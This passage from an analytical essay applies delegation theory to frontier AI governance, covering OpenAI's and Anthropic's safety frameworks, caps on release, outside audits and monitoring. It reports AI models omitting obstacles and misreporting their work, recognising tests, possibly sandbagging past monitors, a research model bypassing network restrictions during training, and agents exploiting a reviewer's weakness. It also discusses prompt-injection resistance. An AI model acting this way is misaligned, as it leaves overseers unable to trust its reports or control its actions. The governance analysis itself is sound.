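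Other parts of the November release are harder to reconcile with the September decision. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it had met when reporting on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the problem milder this time or tolerated more of it, but outsiders can't tell which because they don't know what threshold it used. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He considers this a step backwards because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which supports his reading.

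A cap on release also can't prevent harm that a model does before release. Jain said that OpenAI holds models to an extremely high standard before it ships them to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models, before any release decision. For a model that can act on its own, the action scale therefore has to start with the first training run that has access to tools.

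### Limits that the company can rewrite

At OpenAI the delegate can change the limits it works under, whereas delegation theory assumes that the principal keeps to the limits it has set. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides, through the same process used for releases. Only the board can reverse either kind of decision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the 2025 version clearly better than the one before but not much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

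A limit like this can still have some effect if the officer is penalized for lifting it. In the earlier example, she has a lean of 0.2, the board has a steep loss (k = 10), and the best cap is 0.46. Suppose she can now lift the cap whenever she likes, but faces a penalty for doing so, such as bad publicity. The table measures that penalty as a distance, so a penalty of 0.5 is as bad for her as a level 0.5 away from the one she prefers.

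| Cost of lifting the cap | Share of states in which she lifts it | Board's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 4.39 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.68 |
| 0.74 or more | 0% | 2.40 |

When lifting the cap has a cost of 0.5, the board does barely better than it would with a fixed rule that nobody could change, which loses 2.70. A stricter cap doesn't help, because the decision-maker just lifts it sooner, and every cap between 0.2 and 0.7 gives the same expected loss of 2.68. So if a company can rewrite its own policy, critics would do better to ask how hard it is to change the threshold than to demand a tighter one.

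The framework does discourage one kind of change. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change, and stays more protective than the rival. The public admission gives OpenAI a reason not to use the exception lightly, as with the exceptions described earlier, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

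Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up no safer.

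That argument has force for a company acting alone, as the discussion of the penalty (1 − q)D showed. The objection is that it lets a pledge lapse when rivals are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In the table's terms, the old pledge also turned out to be easy to lift, and this will make the next pledge by any developer less believable. A company that found a unilateral promise too burdensome could have replaced it with a conditional one, to pause if named competitors did the same and let outsiders verify it. Such a promise wouldn't give a rival the market. It would require some agreement on verification, which no single company can supply, though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September.

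### What outside audit and law add

The law mainly makes it harder for developers to change a limit quietly. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. As passed in 2025, the California law requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it lets the developer decide where to set the limit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. Publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger, up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

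Outside testing improves what the board knows. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants third-party tests, and it promises them only when they are available and feasible. A delegate who chooses the examiner can avoid examiners likely to find problems. A government institute that picks its own tests avoids this weakness, and OpenAI's announcements had given no reason to expect the British result on supplier attacks. That result became public only after the release, too late for the decision on Astra, though it could inform the decision on the next model. The board could make better use of the institute by requiring its results before a Critical model goes on sale.

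Outside testers have no power to stop a release. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Within OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it is not public whether the board has ever reversed a release decision.

### When the delegate is itself an AI system

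A model that can write exploits makes thousands of small decisions about whom to help and with what, and no officer sees most of them. The model therefore has delegated discretion too. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude limits this discretion by combining a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, with broad judgement about everything else.

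An absolute prohibition is better than judgement when the expected harm from mistaken help exceeds the expected benefit of harmless answers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests of some kind is dangerous, and a model using its judgement mistakenly helps with 8.5 per cent of the dangerous ones and refuses 5 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, judgement gains 0.999 × 0.95 times the benefit of a harmless answer per request and loses 0.001 × 0.085 times the harm of a dangerous one. Refusing everything is therefore the better rule only if the harm is more than about 11,000 times the benefit. Help with a phishing email falls far below that ratio, but help with a pandemic pathogen far exceeds it. The list of prohibitions should therefore be short, and requests should be on it because of the size of the harm, not because they are distasteful.

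The calculation assumes that the model always obeys the prohibition, so the prohibited thing has to be easy to recognise. A breach of "never write a working exploit" is easier to recognise than a breach of "never help a criminal", which requires the model to guess at intentions. But a rule like the first also stops honest researchers, as OpenAI's customers have found. A list of prohibitions has the further practical advantage that the model can always obey all of them at once by declining.

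Other people can also try to talk a model out of its rules, for example by planting instructions for it in a web page or document. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in its tests, up from 96.23 per cent. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds fell from 98 per cent to 19 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a prohibition on an agent that constantly reads hostile material still needs a second barrier outside the model, such as withholding the permissions the agent would need to break the rule.

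The model's own test results should never loosen these limits by themselves, because, as Bergemann and colleagues showed, a low score must not lead to a looser cap. OpenAI's framework follows the same logic. It treats a one-off test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and calls for a cautious upper estimate when a model may be holding back. Astra could underperform without the monitors noticing, so OpenAI should have a good reason before it relaxes that rule.

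### Monitoring the limit

The board can also estimate the lean from the share of decisions at the cap, one of the warning signs from other fields. When all states are equally likely, the expected share is 1 − c + b, where c is the cap and b is the lean, so the board can subtract 1 − c from the observed share to estimate b. For example, a cap of 0.8 and a lean of 0.2 give an expected share of 0.40.

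| Cap and loss function | Expected share at the cap | Observed share | Estimated lean | New best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, quadratic | 40% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.46, steep with k = 10 | 74% | 80% | 0.26 | A fixed level of 0.23 |

In the first row, the board should expect the share to rise to 60 per cent after it lowers the cap, so a higher share then isn't a sign of a new problem. In the second row, the six-point difference between 74 and 80 per cent is enough to end the officer's discretion altogether, and the board would need about 210 decisions to detect it with reasonable confidence (two standard errors).

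There are far too few release decisions to estimate reliably how often the officer reaches the cap. Three Astra versions came up for release between September and November, and two went out at roughly the implied cap. If the officer's true rate of reaching the cap were 40 per cent, the officer would still reach it in at least two of three decisions 35 per cent of the time. Ten decisions would give the board some evidence of the officer's lean. If leans of 0.1 and 0.3 seem equally likely at the start, and the officer reaches a cap of 0.8 in six of ten cases, the larger lean becomes 5.6 times as likely as the smaller one.

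Smaller decisions are more common. A developer can count requests for access to restricted functions, exceptions to security rules, and tasks in which an agent runs into a permission it lacks. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, which is plenty for comparing proportions. How an AI delegate behaves after it reaches a limit matters more than how often it reaches one. In another OpenAI test, an automatic reviewer rejected an agent's action, and the testers recorded whether the agent stopped, looked for a safer way, tried nearly the same command again, or exploited a weakness to get around the reviewer. The last two count as failures.

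If the officer often asks for the maximum access the cap allows, either her bias toward access or the right level of access may be higher than the board expected. To help tell which, the board can review a sample of these decisions some months later and ask whether more access would have been right. It should also expect the share of decisions at the cap to fall as models become more dangerous. If models get better at hacking and she still asks for the maximum as often, either the safeguards have improved to match or her bias has grown.

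Besides the share, it is worth recording every change to the limit, with the date, the reason and whether a pending decision depended on it. It is also worth recording how long it takes to stop an activity. On 20 September an OpenAI research model bypassed its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours after that. Under a procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert had top priority and staff couldn't show it was false, the pause came about two hours late.

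The records have to come from the systems around the model, not from the model's own account. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and its successor leaves out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. An agent's log of its own work would therefore be least accurate in the cases the board most needs to see.
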